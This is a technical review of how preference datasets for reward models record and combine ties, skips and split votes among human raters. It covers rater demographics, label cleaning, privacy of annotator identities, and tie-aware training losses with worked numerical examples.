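Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Binary*, propose a simpler account, in which raters disagree because a prompt has several correct answers or because the responses are paraphrases of each other. Their three annotators sorted 150 pairs from six datasets and judged that 106 of the prompts allowed several correct answers and that 26 of the pairs were paraphrases.

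The annotators estimated how many people out of ten would prefer each response, rather than voting for the one they preferred themselves. The study therefore records where three people expected disagreement, not where it occurred. Zhang and colleagues' list of causes doesn't include paraphrases, possibly because few raters would call one paraphrase significantly better than another, so such pairs would have dropped out at the start.

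Some pairs are ambiguous even to trained annotators. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) gave fewer than 20 trained annotators a detailed protocol, a guideline for each pair, and access to search engines and language models. In some of the pairs the annotators still found ambiguous, the user had asked a vague question and both responses asked for clarification in slightly different words. In others, the choice depended on subtle differences of tone or on how much information or caution a person expected. The researchers discarded a pair if an annotator couldn't decide.

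They also had people relabel part of the finished data without help from language models. The new labels matched the originals on 81 per cent of objective pairs and 76 per cent of subjective ones, a small gap. Both figures would probably have been lower with the undecidable pairs included.

### Language models as judges of divided pairs

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether a language model acting as a judge would call a tie when people were divided. They argue that it ideally should. The judge used the instructions from Arena-Hard, a test of chat models, and the table shows how often it named a winner.

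| How people had voted | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| No one rejected the majority's choice | 73.1% | 64.6% |
| Most called a tie | 42.6% | 51.9% |
| Divided | 73.8% | 57.3% |
| Divided, with significant preferences on both sides | 76.0% | 65.0% |

On MultiPref, the judge picked a winner as often when annotators disagreed as when they agreed. On HelpSteer2, it picked a winner somewhat less often when they disagreed, but this difference disappeared when annotators had significant preferences for opposite responses.

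Naming a winner on a divided pair can be reasonable, because three raters out of four may have favoured that response. The more serious problem is that the judge favoured particular policies. On divided pairs where one response complied with a request and the other refused, the complying response won 68 per cent of the time and lost 18 per cent. When both responses refused, one that encouraged the user to seek professional help won 77 per cent of the time against one that didn't. A response that plainly said it couldn't comply won only 22 per cent of the time.

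A developer might decide that its assistant should refuse whenever some users would want it to, or should ask for clarification when a request is vague. Tests with automatic judges can penalise both policies. Zhang and colleagues examined the 50 prompts from a test called WildBench that they predicted would be most divisive. Twenty-one involved a choice between complying and refusing, and the judge favoured compliance every time. In six other cases, a model asked for clarification, and it lost five times.

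### Do different groups of people disagree?

Raters' backgrounds might explain some disagreements. PRISM, PluriHarms and a survey published with Community Alignment are relevant to this question, as are the safety ratings in *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023), which came from people of different ages and ethnicities.

| Source | Who took part | What they judged |
|---|---|---|
| PluriHarms | 100 people in the US | The harmfulness of the same 150 requests, from 0 to 100 |
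| DICES | 104 people in the US, after exclusions | The safety of the same 350 conversations |
| PRISM | 1,500 English speakers born in 75 countries | Responses to their own prompts, on a slider |
| Community Alignment survey | 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India | Which of four responses they preferred, for 20 prompts each |

PluriHarms allows the most direct comparison between the effects of raters' backgrounds and the content of requests, because every rater rated every request. Li and colleagues recorded each rater's demographics, moral values, empathy and familiarity with AI, as well as features of each request, such as the kind of harm it might lead to.

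| What the statistical model included | Variation in ratings explained |
|---|---|
| Traits of the rater | 2.3% |
| Traits and combinations of traits | 6.9% |
| Features of the request | 27.3% |
| Traits, features and combinations of the two | About 30% |

People who had experienced more online toxicity or used social media more tended to give higher harm ratings. Men, liberals and more educated people tended to give lower ones. Race or ethnicity, income, sexual orientation and the importance of religion had no detectable effect on their own.

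Some of these traits did affect how people reacted to particular kinds of request, but the effects were very small. White raters, for example, reacted slightly more strongly than others to requests involving harm to children. The largest coefficient was 0.036, meaning that being one standard deviation higher on a trait changed the effect of a one-standard-deviation difference in a request by 0.036 standard deviations. Li and colleagues searched hundreds of combinations, so some of the smaller effects may be due to chance.

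Li and colleagues reasonably argue that the 2.3 per cent looks small partly because most of the variation is between requests, which a rater's traits can't explain. A rater's own past answers do help predict their other ratings. When GPT-4.1 was given the average ratings of 100 requests, its predictions of individuals' ratings of other requests were off by about 25 points, compared with about 20 when it was given the person's own ratings of those 100 requests instead.

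People therefore differ in ways that their own answers show better than the recorded traits do. Some of this improvement may come from learning how a person uses the scale (such as whether she often gives scores near 100) rather than what she values. The fullest model left roughly 70 per cent of the variation unexplained, and part of that is raters' inconsistency.

Aroyo and colleagues recruited 123 raters, aiming for equal numbers in 12 combinations of age group and ethnicity. The raters read conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot, and answered "yes", "no" or "unsure" to questions about harm, bias, misinformation and other problems. The researchers excluded 19 raters, including some who had worked suspiciously fast or given every conversation the same label. These exclusions probably removed careless work, but they could also have removed someone with an unusually strict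 or lenient standard.

Which racial group agrees most depends on the measure. By a measure of inter-rater reliability, Latine raters agreed with one another significantly more than other groups did. By the share of raters who chose the most popular answer, White raters agreed most and multiracial raters least. Both results can be correct, because only the first measure corrects for agreement expected by chance. There were only 13 multiracial raters, so their result is especially uncertain. Agreement within a group also doesn't show whether that group considers the chatbot less safe than another group does.

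In PRISM, participants chose what to talk about, so their backgrounds could affect both their prompts and their ratings. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* found that 11 per cent of the links it tested between identity and topic were statistically significant, compared with about 1 per cent expected by chance. Older people, for instance, discussed elections and travel more than younger people did. Still, 84 per cent of the clusters of similar prompts were at least as demographically mixed as a random sample would be.

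Preferences among the 21 models also varied by region. Mistral 7B ranked seven places higher among participants in Africa than overall, while Llama 7B ranked seven places lower in Asia. Some of these shifts may be due to chance, since random samples of 100 participants also produced very different rankings of the leading models. Others could be due to differences in topic between regions.

Individuals also disagreed a lot. In the US sample, even the most widely liked model had only a 45 per cent chance of being someone's favourite when shown with three randomly chosen others, compared with 25 per cent if people had no preferences. People's preferences still differed when they asked the same question, such as whether God exists.

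The Community Alignment survey was designed to find differences in values. For most prompts, three of the four responses represented two opposing values, such as religious tradition and secular reasoning, and a balance between them. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* found wide variation within all five countries, with substantial numbers of people favouring each combination of the values studied. A person's country would therefore be a poor guide to which response they prefer.

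Some of that variation may be noise. Each person judged about 14 prompts across the two main value dimensions, so if the prompts were split evenly, each score averages about seven choices. If people picked at random among the three value responses, their scores would have a standard deviation of about 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1, and many people would appear to favour one side. The researchers would need to check whether people lean the same way on a second set of prompts.

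The survey also suggests why style is so prominent in Zhang and colleagues' list. When the researchers drew four responses from the same language model, most sets included no response that favoured tradition. Raters can't disagree over whether to prefer a religious or a secular answer if both responses are secular, but they can still disagree about length and format. In a dataset with more varied responses, values might account for more of the disagreement.

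### Is harmfulness more divisive than helpfulness?

The evidence conflicts on whether annotators agree more about safety than about helpfulness. They agreed more about harmlessness in *RMB* (86 per cent, against 70 per cent for helpfulness), but slightly less about safety in *Safe RLHF* (67 per cent, against 69 per cent for helpfulness). The *Safe RLHF* comparison is fairer in one respect, because raters answered both questions about the same pairs.

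The mix of clear and borderline cases could explain the conflict. Li and colleagues included a few clearly harmful requests, such as one about which skyscrapers would be easy to destroy with a car bomb, and a few clearly harmless ones, such as one about tailoring a CV. The average ratings were about 92 and 7, respectively. Raters disagreed most about requests of moderate to fairly high harm. One example asked which objects the academic literature most often documents in cases of self-harm, which might be a researcher's question or a sign of danger.

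Suppose raters agree on 95 per cent of clear cases and 55 per cent of borderline ones. A dataset with 80 per cent clear cases would show 87 per cent agreement, and one with 30 per cent clear cases would show 67 per cent. These invented figures come close to the results for harmlessness in *RMB* and safety in *Safe RLHF*, although nobody designed the two studies to differ in this way. The same could happen with helpfulness, where raters can easily choose a correct answer over a wrong one but find it hard to choose between two good answers.

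People can agree that helpfulness is important and still disagree about which response is more helpful. PRISM participants largely agreed that factuality, fluency and helpfulness matter, giving them average importance scores of 86 to 89 out of 100. Their scores for how important it is that a model reflects their values averaged 54 and varied much more.

Zhang and colleagues' results are only indirect evidence. Safety refusals caused disagreement in MultiPref but not in HelpSteer2, probably because the datasets contained different amounts of risky material. Judging a refusal also involves both harm and usefulness. When raters disagree about whether an assistant should explain how to physically discipline a pet, some may think the explanation is harmful, while others may agree that it carries some risk but consider it useful enough to give.

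## How to record ties, skips and split votes

A rater may have five answers to choose from, but a reward model needs a single target for each pair, usually a number between 0 and 1 that represents how strongly people favour response A. The developer has to decide whether a tie, a both-bad vote or a skip should get a number and, if so, which one.

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained simulated robots and Atari-playing programs by showing people pairs of one- to two-second clips of behaviour. A person could prefer either clip, call them equally good, or say that she couldn't compare them. The researchers stored a target μ of 1 if she preferred the first clip, 0 if she preferred the second, and 0.5 if she called them equal. If she couldn't compare them, they stored nothing.

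Training then minimises this loss, where P is the predicted probability that a person prefers the first clip:

loss = −μ × log P − (1 − μ) × log(1 − P)

When μ is 1, the loss falls as P rises towards 1. When μ is 0.5, the loss is lowest at P = 0.5, which requires equal scores. A tie therefore pulls the two scores together, while an incomparable pair has no effect on them. Christiano and colleagues noted that ties still give the reward model significant information, as long as they aren't too common.

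This rule distinguishes pairs that are equal from pairs that can't be compared. But the database omits the incomparable pairs, so its users can't count them. A developer needs that count to work out how much skipping could have biased the results.

### Weak preferences and ties

Later developers often discarded close calls. In 2022, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic asked raters how strong their preferences were, but dropped the weakest ones and gave the rest equal weight. Meta's raters for Llama 3 rated the strength of each preference on a four-point scale. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta trained only on the top two levels, "significantly better" and "better".

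Meta had some reason to drop the two lowest preference levels, since its Llama 2 reward models could barely predict choices at the lowest level. But the models predicted "slightly better" choices more accurately, so dropping both levels probably also discards some real preferences.

Dropping ties can remove a lot of data. In the version of MultiPref that *ResponseRank* (2025) used, 26 per cent of individual answers were ties. The researchers ignored ties in both training and testing, so their accuracy figures don't cover pairs whose combined label was a tie.

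In *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024), Chen, Yang and colleagues call it wasteful to discard ties that were expensive to collect. They add a flag to each pair, 0 for a win and 1 for a tie, and train with a formula that gives ties their own probability. The flag takes up almost no space, and a developer who wants only wins can still use it to filter out the ties.

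HelpSteer2-Preference gave raters no tie option. Wang and colleagues wanted to discourage noncommittal answers and make raters look harder at small differences. Their results give that choice some support. Raters had also scored each response for helpfulness out of five, and when the two scores were equal, raters still showed a consistent preference for one response in 45.5 per cent of cases. A developer who turned equal scores into ties would have lost those preferences.

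Raters for HelpSteer2-Preference had no option to judge two responses equal, but 22 per cent of pairs ended up with a combined preference of 0 because the raters' answers cancelled out. Someone who didn't know this could easily misread a 0 as a judgement that the responses were equal.

### Both-bad votes and skips

Fewer than 10 per cent of the pairs in HelpSteer2-Preference had fewer than three useful answers. Wang and colleagues explain that raters had either skipped the pair because they couldn't rate it effectively or answered that neither response was valid. The figure combines these two reasons, so it doesn't show how common each was.

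When Meta trained Llama 3 to use tools such as search engines, raters edited one of the two messages if both had major problems, and the conversation continued from the edited version. Editing takes longer than clicking "both bad", but it gives the developer an example of a better response.

Kovuru and Jannu (2026), in *CoArena*, describe a site where people compare two AI agents that have carried out the same task on a computer. A judge can pick a side, call a tie, call both results unacceptable, or abstain. The site stores "both unacceptable" under its own label, because it is a statement about quality, but scores it as a tie, because it favours neither agent. If a judge abstains, the site records the reason, leaves the abstention out of the scores, and returns the comparison to the queue for someone else. It also publishes abstention rates for each reason. (The paper sets out a method,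 and its numbers are illustrations rather than measurements.)

Scoring "both unacceptable" as a tie can be wrong, since one unacceptable result may be much worse than the other. But the site still has the original label, so it can drop or rescore those votes later.

### Split votes

HelpSteer2-Preference used a scale from −3 (the first response is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), with no 0. Wang and colleagues handled split votes by storing the rounded average of the three closest answers, unless those answers spanned more than two points or the average came to 0. These filtering steps also raised the dataset's kappa.

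Together, these steps remove every pair on which the three closest answers favour different responses. If the three answers fall on both sides of the scale but span no more than two points, they must be a mix of −1s and 1s, so their average is a third of a point above or below 0 and rounds to 0.

Raters may have disagreed even when the combined label shows a clear preference. For example, if four raters answer −2, −2, −1 and 3, the combined label is −2, which clearly favors the first response but doesn't show that one rater thought the second was much better.

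Some researchers keep the split as a fraction. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) excludes ties and uses the share of raters who chose each response as its target. *ResponseRank* instead draws one of MultiPref's four answers at random for each pair, to imitate developers who collect only one answer per pair. A three-to-one split is then recorded as an ordinary win, and a quarter of the time the recorded winner is the minority's choice.

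### One set of answers, several targets

Suppose six raters compare the two necklace answers, A (the short one) and B (the long one). Two choose A, one chooses B, one calls a tie, one says both are bad, and one skips. The last column below gives the score difference between A and B that would fit each target exactly.

| Rule | Target for A | Score gap |
|---|---|---|
| Majority of the A and B votes | 1 | No finite gap |
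| Share of the A and B votes | 2/3 = 0.67 | 0.69 |
| Tie counts as half; both-bad and skip left out | 2.5/4 = 0.63 | 0.51 |
| Tie and both-bad count as halves; skip left out | 3/5 = 0.60 | 0.41 |
| Tie, both-bad and skip all count as halves | 3.5/6 = 0.58 | 0.34 |
| CoArena's rule for several judges | 0.50 | 0 |
| Unanimous pairs only | Pair deleted | None |

CoArena's rule combines the votes before scoring them. A side wins only if it gets more votes than the other side and more than the ties and both-bad votes combined. If A gets two votes, B gets one, and two are ties or both-bad, the pair is recorded as a tie, which gives A a score of 0.50. Scoring each vote separately and then averaging would give A 0.60, even though both methods count a single tie or both-bad vote as half a win.

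Several of these targets are correct answers to different questions. Among raters who preferred one response, 67 per cent chose A. If all six raters had been forced to choose, and the three who did not choose had picked at random, A would have received 58 per cent of the votes on average. In any one such survey, A could have received anything from 33 to 83 per cent, depending on how those three voted. The majority rule is harder to defend as a measure of opinion, because it gives this pair the same target as a pair for which all six raters chose A.

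With only six raters, chance matters more than the choice between 0.58 and 0.67. But chance errors tend to cancel out over thousands of pairs, while errors from a rule that always pulls contested pairs towards 0.5, or always deletes them, do not.

### Correcting labels that look wrong

Some stored labels are plainly mistakes. In one pair from Anthropic's public data, a user asks what to buy a dog for Christmas. The "chosen" response suggests talking to the dog and letting it say what it needs, while the "rejected" one recommends a large dog bed and some toys.

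Yeh, Tao and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?*, looked for such mistakes by scoring Anthropic's pairs with eight highly rated reward models. On 7 per cent of pairs, none of the eight models' scores matched the human label, and on another 19 per cent, only one to three models' scores did.

Three annotators then reviewed 160 of the pairs. They could prefer either response or say that both were good or both were bad, and they explained their answers. The researchers examined pairs where all eight models and most of the reviewers rejected the original label. They judged 64 per cent of these to be clear labelling mistakes and attributed another 18 per cent to subjective requests or differing standards. In the remaining 18 per cent, they judged both responses to be harmful, wrong or irrelevant.

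For their cleaned dataset, HH-Clean, Yeh and colleagues reversed every label that all eight models rejected. They also removed the harmlessness pairs where only one to three models agreed with the label, nearly a third of the harmlessness data, because reviewers had often found both responses in these pairs bad. They kept the other contested pairs, including subjective ones, to preserve the variety of opinion.

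They trained one model on the cleaned data and another on the original. GPT-4o judged the first at least as good as the second on 77 of 100 prompts. Accuracy at predicting preferences also rose from 72 to 83 per cent. But each model was tested on its own version of the data, and labels chosen to fit reward models are probably easier for another model to predict.

The weakness of this method is that it uses reward models to overrule the people whose preferences the data is supposed to record. If all eight models score long answers higher, the cleaning will treat a rater who consistently prefers short ones as careless and reverse her votes. GPT-4o might have the same bias and rate the result favorably. Yeh and colleagues acknowledge that even leading reward models may not match what people prefer.

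They also suggest a gentler approach, in which raters recheck any label that conflicts with all the models and either correct a mistaken click or confirm their answer. A developer can also allow for mistakes without trying to find them. Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10 per cent chance that a person answers at random, so their reward model could never predict a choice with more than 95 per cent confidence. This limits the effect of any single mistaken label.

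### Keeping every vote

Prabhakaran, Mostafazadeh Davani and Díaz (2021), in *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets*, argue for keeping individual answers. They describe four levels of detail that a dataset can offer. For the six raters above, the first level would be the label "A", and the second would be the number of votes for each answer. The third would link each answer to an anonymous rater code, and the fourth would add information about the raters, such as their age or values.

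Vote counts are enough to calculate any of the targets in the table. Identifying groups of raters who consistently share preferences also requires a code for each rater that links their answers across the dataset.

Prabhakaran and colleagues examined whom majority labels represent by comparing individual annotators with the majority on eight tasks involving emotion, sentiment and hate speech. On the disgust task, 27 of 82 annotators had a kappa below 0.3 with the majority label. On sentiment, over 450 of 1,481 annotators had very low agreement with it. Some of these annotators may have been careless and others may have held a consistent minority view, but readers can't tell which from the majority labels alone.

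Average agreement with the majority on sentiment was 0.42 for White annotators and 0.37 for Black annotators. The difference was statistically significant but small compared with the standard deviation within each group, which was about 0.26. Agreement did not differ significantly by gender or political affiliation.

They recommend that developers release individual answers, preferably anonymously, and let users decide whether and how to combine them. The original HelpSteer2 release, for example, contained only average scores and left out pairs with high disagreement, according to *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025). Zhang and colleagues later released the individual answers, including those for the excluded pairs, which raised the total from about 10,000 pairs to 12,000. With only the first release, they couldn't have studied why raters disagreed.

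Not every stored vote is informative. Training on all of them with equal weight is also a rule for handling split votes, and it treats a careless click like a considered choice. Collecting several votes per pair also costs money. A budget of 6,000 judgments can pay for six raters on 1,000 pairs or one rater on 6,000 pairs, and a developer who mainly wants to cover many kinds of request may reasonably choose the second.

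### Sorting answers before combining them

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, another version of their paper on unstable ratings, argue that developers should first find out whether an answer reflects a preference at all. They suggest a different treatment for each of their four categories:

- **Non-attitudes:** leave them out or give them less weight.
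- **Constructed preferences:** improve the question, and interpret the answers with caution.
- **Mistakes in the task:** fix the task or screen the raters.
- **Genuine preferences:** train on them, using methods that can represent disagreement.

One participant rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100. This is a good reason to sort votes rather than keep them all, because a developer who kept every vote would treat the three scores as evidence about what people value in a greeting.

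One objection is that better statistics could do the same job. For example, a reward model could include a parameter for each rater's reliability and so rely less on erratic raters. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that a single scale of noise cannot distinguish an answer that contains no information from one that is informative but depends on the wording. This is persuasive against simple noise models. A more elaborate model could include the effect of wording, but only if the dataset recorded which wording each rater saw. Either way, the developer needs more data than which response won each comparison.

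Sorting also has practical limits. Nobody can classify a vote from a rater who saw the pair only once. Showing her the pair again can reveal that she changed her mind, but not whether she had no opinion, noticed something new or misread the text. Screening out unreliable people in advance doesn't look promising either, because demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained little or none of the variation in how inconsistent raters were, although inconsistency was measured indirectly. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is still unknown whether filtering or reweighting answers in this way produces better reward models.

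A developer can store the raw answers without settling this argument, then try reversing suspicious labels, using every vote or removing non-attitudes. If the dataset contains only the results of one of these methods, nobody can try the others.

### Protecting raters' identities

The main reason not to release everything is privacy. A pseudonymous identifier replaces a rater's name with a code, such as r017. Researchers can use the code to compare her answers across pairs, but the linked answers also form a profile of her. In Community Alignment, for example, one annotator could complete as many as 249 conversations. According to *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, annotators were told to judge responses by their own preferences, values and interests. The researchers wanted data that nobody could trace to an individual.

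*When the Majority is Wrong* (2023) warns that identifiers allow detailed predictions of a person's ratings, which may be a concern on sensitive tasks. Questions about traits such as sexual orientation are also risky in places where people face discrimination for them. The paper found that survey answers about people's online preferences were useful for predicting their ratings and less invasive.

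But *Accurate and Data-Efficient Toxicity Prediction when Annotators Disagree* (2024) found that survey answers could be used to predict annotators' demographics, especially race and gender, much better than chance. A dataset may therefore still reveal annotators' race after the column for it is deleted.

*Clinical Uncertainty Impacts Machine Learning Evaluations* (2025) argues that releasing individual annotations of medical data usually carries little risk, because the annotators are mostly professionals who have given informed consent. It adds that identifying them would take considerable effort and prior knowledge if the data has random identifiers and only loose timestamps. This argument probably holds for preference pairs about computer code, but it is weaker for pairs about religion or politics, where a choice may reveal much more about the annotator than an X-ray reading does.

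Having more annotators may help. *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (2023) trained a model on 5,002 individual annotators, compared with 18 and 82 in earlier work. According to the paper, better privacy would also require an effective way to combine the predictions for individuals, which it didn't study.

A developer can also store more than it publishes. It could issue new random codes with each release, give the week instead of the exact time, and withhold written reasons that might identify someone. Leaving out background information protects raters further, but then outsiders can't check whether the data underrepresents a group.

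### A record that keeps the answers apart

The record below combines the anonymous individual answers that Prabhakaran and colleagues recommend; the repeats, varied wording and randomised order that Ghafouri and colleagues need for their tests; and the reasons for abstaining that Kovuru and Jannu store. No single source proposes this combination. Each field prevents a particular misreading.

The exact question matters because "chosen" can mean opposite things. In Anthropic's red-teaming data, for example, the "chosen" response was the more harmful one. The options offered also matter, because a vote for A is weaker evidence of a preference if the rater couldn't call a tie.

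A record of display order would have helped NVIDIA explain why the combined preference in HelpSteer2-Preference favoured the second response more often (41.6 per cent of pairs) than the first (36.5 per cent). Wang and colleagues suggest that stronger models may have written more of the second responses, or that raters may have favoured whichever response they read last. The developer can separate these explanations by showing each rater the responses in a random order and recording that order.

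The first part of the record is the same for every rater. The entries here, including the question and the answers, are invented for the necklace pair.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Prompt | Is a gold or a silver necklace a better gift? |
| Response A | The 53-word answer |
| Response B | The 356-word answer |
| Exact question | "Which response would you find more helpful?" |
| Options offered | A, B, equally helpful, both bad, cannot judge |
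| Strengths offered | Slight, strong |

The second part has one row for each answer.

| Rater | Week | Shown first | Raw answer | Strength | Reason for skip | Repeat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| r017 | 1 | A | A | Slight | – | No |
| r052 | 1 | B | A | Strong | – | No |
| r088 | 1 | A | B | Slight | – | No |
| r103 | 1 | B | Equally helpful | – | – | No |
| r140 | 1 | A | Both bad | – | – | No |
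| r201 | 1 | B | Cannot judge | – | Can't weigh detail against brevity | No |
| r017 | 2 | B | B | Slight | – | Yes |

The developer keeps the reduction rule in a separate file, with a version number. For example, the rule "Use first answers only. Divide the votes for A by the votes for A or B" gives a target of 0.67. Without the repeat flag, the developer would count r017 twice and get 0.50. The developer can also see from the record that r017 picked whichever response appeared first both times. That may be a coincidence, but if she does it on most of her repeats, she is probably choosing by position without comparing the responses.

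Keeping the rule separate also lets a site correct its ratings later. CoArena regularly recalculates its published ratings from all the stored judgments it accepts, so if a judge retracts a vote or the site excludes one, the next calculation leaves it out. A running score that changes after each vote can't be corrected this way.

Public datasets from 2024 to 2026 contain many of these fields, though no one dataset on this list has them all:

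- **Question and guidelines:** The papers on Community Alignment and *HelpSteer3-Preference* both print the instructions that raters received.
- **Individual answers:** The release by Zhang and colleagues covers MultiPref and HelpSteer2. PluriHarms also has individual ratings, along with information about the raters.
- **Strength:** MultiPref records this, as well as the time each annotation took and separate preferences for helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness, as *ResponseRank* describes.
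- **Reasons:** Community Alignment includes many written explanations, but these explain choices rather than skips.
- **Excluded pairs:** NVIDIA included some pairs in the *HelpSteer3-Preference* release that it didn't use to train its reward models, so other researchers can apply a different rule to them.

The most obvious gap is the lack of deliberate repeats. Ghafouri and colleagues chose PRISM and PluriHarms because the same people had rated similar prompts, and they report that more widely used datasets lack the repeated items, varied wording or timing information needed for their tests. A developer can add repeats to an old dataset only if it can still reach the raters. But the software that shows each pair already has the question, the options and the display order, so saving them takes almost no extra work.

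## What reward models learn from ties and split votes

Suppose a developer has stored a target of 0.67 for the short necklace answer, because two-thirds of the raters who picked a side chose it. Training now has to find scores for the two answers that fit this number. It does so by minimising the cross-entropy loss, the same one that Christiano and colleagues used for their simulated robots:

loss = −m × log σ(d) − (1 − m) × log(1 − σ(d))

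Here m is the target and d is the short answer's score minus the long answer's. σ(d) = 1 / (1 + e^−d) is the Bradley-Terry probability that a rater picks the short answer.

The slope of this loss is σ(d) − m. While the predicted probability is below the target, the slope is negative and training widens the gap between the scores. Above the target, training narrows it. The balance point is where σ(d) equals m:

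best gap = log(m / (1 − m))

Different ways of counting the same six answers give targets of 0.67, 0.60 and 0.58, which correspond to reward gaps of about 0.69, 0.41 and 0.34. The last gap is about half the first, although their targets differ by only 8 percentage points.

With a hard label of 1, training on that pair alone would keep widening the gap between the two scores. In practice the gap stays finite because the developer stops training at some point and the same model has to fit thousands of other pairs. Its final size therefore depends more on those two factors than on how many people prefer the short answer.

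The developer can store each vote separately instead of calculating the share first. This leads to the same gap, because only the average of the labels matters.

### What a score gap can't represent

The loss depends only on d, the difference between the two responses' scores, so a both-bad vote stored as 0.5 has the same effect on the scores as a both-good vote. The model may still learn that the two responses are bad if raters also compared them with good ones, but the both-bad vote doesn't help it learn this. To use the information in that vote, the developer needs another kind of target, such as a rating of each response from 1 to 5.

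A target of one half is also ambiguous because it could come from six raters who all called a tie, or from three who firmly preferred the short answer and three who firmly preferred the long one. The best gap is 0 in both cases, so training on these scores doesn't push an assistant towards either answer. That is fine if users don't mind which answer they get, but if they are divided, many will get the one they like less, and the developer might have wanted the assistant to ask which they prefer.

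### Giving ties their own probability

The Bradley-Terry model allows only two outcomes, a win for A or a win for B. Statisticians extended it to ties decades ago. Chen and colleagues applied two of these extensions to language models, adding a tie flag to each training pair.

Rao and Kupper (1967) supposed that judges can't perceive very small differences. A judge declares a tie when the difference she perceives is below a threshold, α:

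P(A wins) = σ(d − α)

P(B wins) = σ(−d − α)

P(tie) = 1 − P(A wins) − P(B wins)

If α is 0, there are no ties and the formulas reduce to Bradley-Terry.

Davidson (1970) started from a different requirement. However common ties are, the ratio of A's wins to B's wins should still be e^d, as it is in Bradley-Terry. He also made the probability of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the two win probabilities (the square root of their product), so that ties are most common when the two sides are evenly matched:

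P(A wins) = e^(d/2) / (e^(d/2) + e^(−d/2) + 2ν)

P(B wins) = e^(−d/2) / (e^(d/2) + e^(−d/2) + 2ν)

P(tie) = 2ν / (e^(d/2) + e^(−d/2) + 2ν)

The number ν sets how common ties are.

With either model, a tie pulls the two scores together, as does a target of one half, but the approaches give different estimates of the gap from the same votes. The last two rows below show the gap that ordinary Bradley-Terry training would produce if the true gap were 1 and equally good responses tied half the time, as Chen and colleagues assume.

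| | Rao and Kupper | Davidson |
|---|---|---|
| A wins | 47.5% | 38.7% |
| Tie | 41.5% | 47.0% |
| B wins | 10.9% | 14.3% |
| Gap if the developer drops ties | 1.47 | 1.00 |
| Gap if ties count as half | 0.77 | 0.50 |

If raters behave as Davidson assumed, dropping ties gives the right gap and counting them as half-votes cuts it in half. If they behave as Rao and Kupper assumed, dropping ties exaggerates the gap and counting them as half-votes understates it by about a quarter. Lee found that counting Arena's ties as half-votes gave smaller margins between closely matched models than dropping them, and calls the larger margins optimistic. But counting ties as half-votes always moves the result towards an even split, so the smaller margins don't show which margins are closer to the truth.

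A forced choice shrinks the gap in the same way if raters toss a coin whenever they would have called a tie. Under that assumption, Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024) proved in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* that the learned gap is always smaller than the true one under Rao and Kupper's model. The shortfall is at most log((1 + θ²) / 2θ), where θ is e^α. In the example above, the limit is 0.51. They propose a correction to the loss function that restores the missing part of the gap.

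The coin-toss assumption is probably too pessimistic, though no human data with ties were available to test it. The raters for HelpSteer2-Preference, who couldn't call a tie, often showed a consistent preference between responses with equal helpfulness scores, so a forced choice on such pairs adds information.

The shrinkage also leaves the order of the responses unchanged, but it still matters because developers usually balance the reward against a penalty for moving too far from the original language model. Halving every gap has the same effect as doubling that penalty, so a developer could correct for it by halving the penalty. But Rao and Kupper's model shrinks small gaps proportionally more than large ones, so no single change to the penalty would correct them all.

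Neither tie model fits real votes well in its basic form. Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues fitted both to votes from Chatbot Arena in *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) and found errors of more than 10 per cent on ties. Letting the tendency to tie vary between pairs of chatbots reduced the errors by two orders of magnitude. This makes sense, since related chatbots tie more often than their score gap alone would suggest. Reward models may need a similar adjustment because some prompts produce more ties than others. The training methods tested so far mostly use one fixed threshold.

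### Margins for strong and shared preferences

A developer who records the strength of each preference can include it in the loss. Meta did this for Llama 2 by subtracting a margin from the score gap:

loss = −log σ(d − margin)

The margin was large when the rater had called a response "significantly better" and small when the rater had judged the two to be close. If the chosen response already scores 1 point more than the other, the remaining push to widen the gap is 0.27 without a margin, on a scale where 1 is the maximum. With a margin of 1, the push is 0.50, the same as for equal scores without a margin. Training therefore widens the gap for longer on strong preferences. If the margin is the same for every pair, the method uses Rao and Kupper's formula for a win, with the margin as the threshold.

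Meta found that the margin made its helpfulness reward model more accurate, especially on pairs where the responses clearly differed. It removed the margin for Llama 3 because the benefit shrank as the dataset grew. By then Meta was also discarding pairs rated at the two weakest levels of preference, which may have left too little variation in preference strength for a margin to be useful.

The strength of raters' preferences does give some information about what other people prefer. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) tested this on NVIDIA's HelpSteer3 data by checking whether the other raters' answers predicted one rater's held-out answer. The test used only pairs on which all the other raters favoured the same response. When their preferences were strong, the remaining rater agreed with them 3.65 percentage points more often than when they were weak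 (95 per cent confidence interval 2.98 to 4.32). The effect is reliable but small. It might have been larger in unfiltered data, since NVIDIA had already dropped outlying answers.

Padmakumar and colleagues base the margin on agreement between raters instead. Most datasets have only one vote per pair, so the researchers had Llama 3 70B judge each training pair ten times and calculated:

margin = |votes for A − 5| / 5

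A vote of 10 to 0 gives a margin of 1, 7 to 3 gives 0.4, and 5 to 5 gives 0. They then tested the reward model on 150 pairs for which three people had estimated how many in ten would prefer each response. The table shows the correlation between the model's predictions and those estimates.

| Test pairs | Standard reward model | With margins |
|---|---|---|
| Several correct answers (106 pairs) | 0.572 | 0.626 |
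| One correct answer (44 pairs) | 0.802 | 0.799 |
| From datasets used in training (100 pairs) | 0.734 | 0.749 |
| From other datasets (50 pairs) | 0.377 | 0.488 |

The margins helped on questions with several correct answers and made almost no difference on questions with one, as the researchers had hoped. But the test is small, and the margins lowered the correlation on two of the six datasets. The researchers also downloaded the standard model but chose the best of several learning rates for their own, so some of the gain may come from better tuning.

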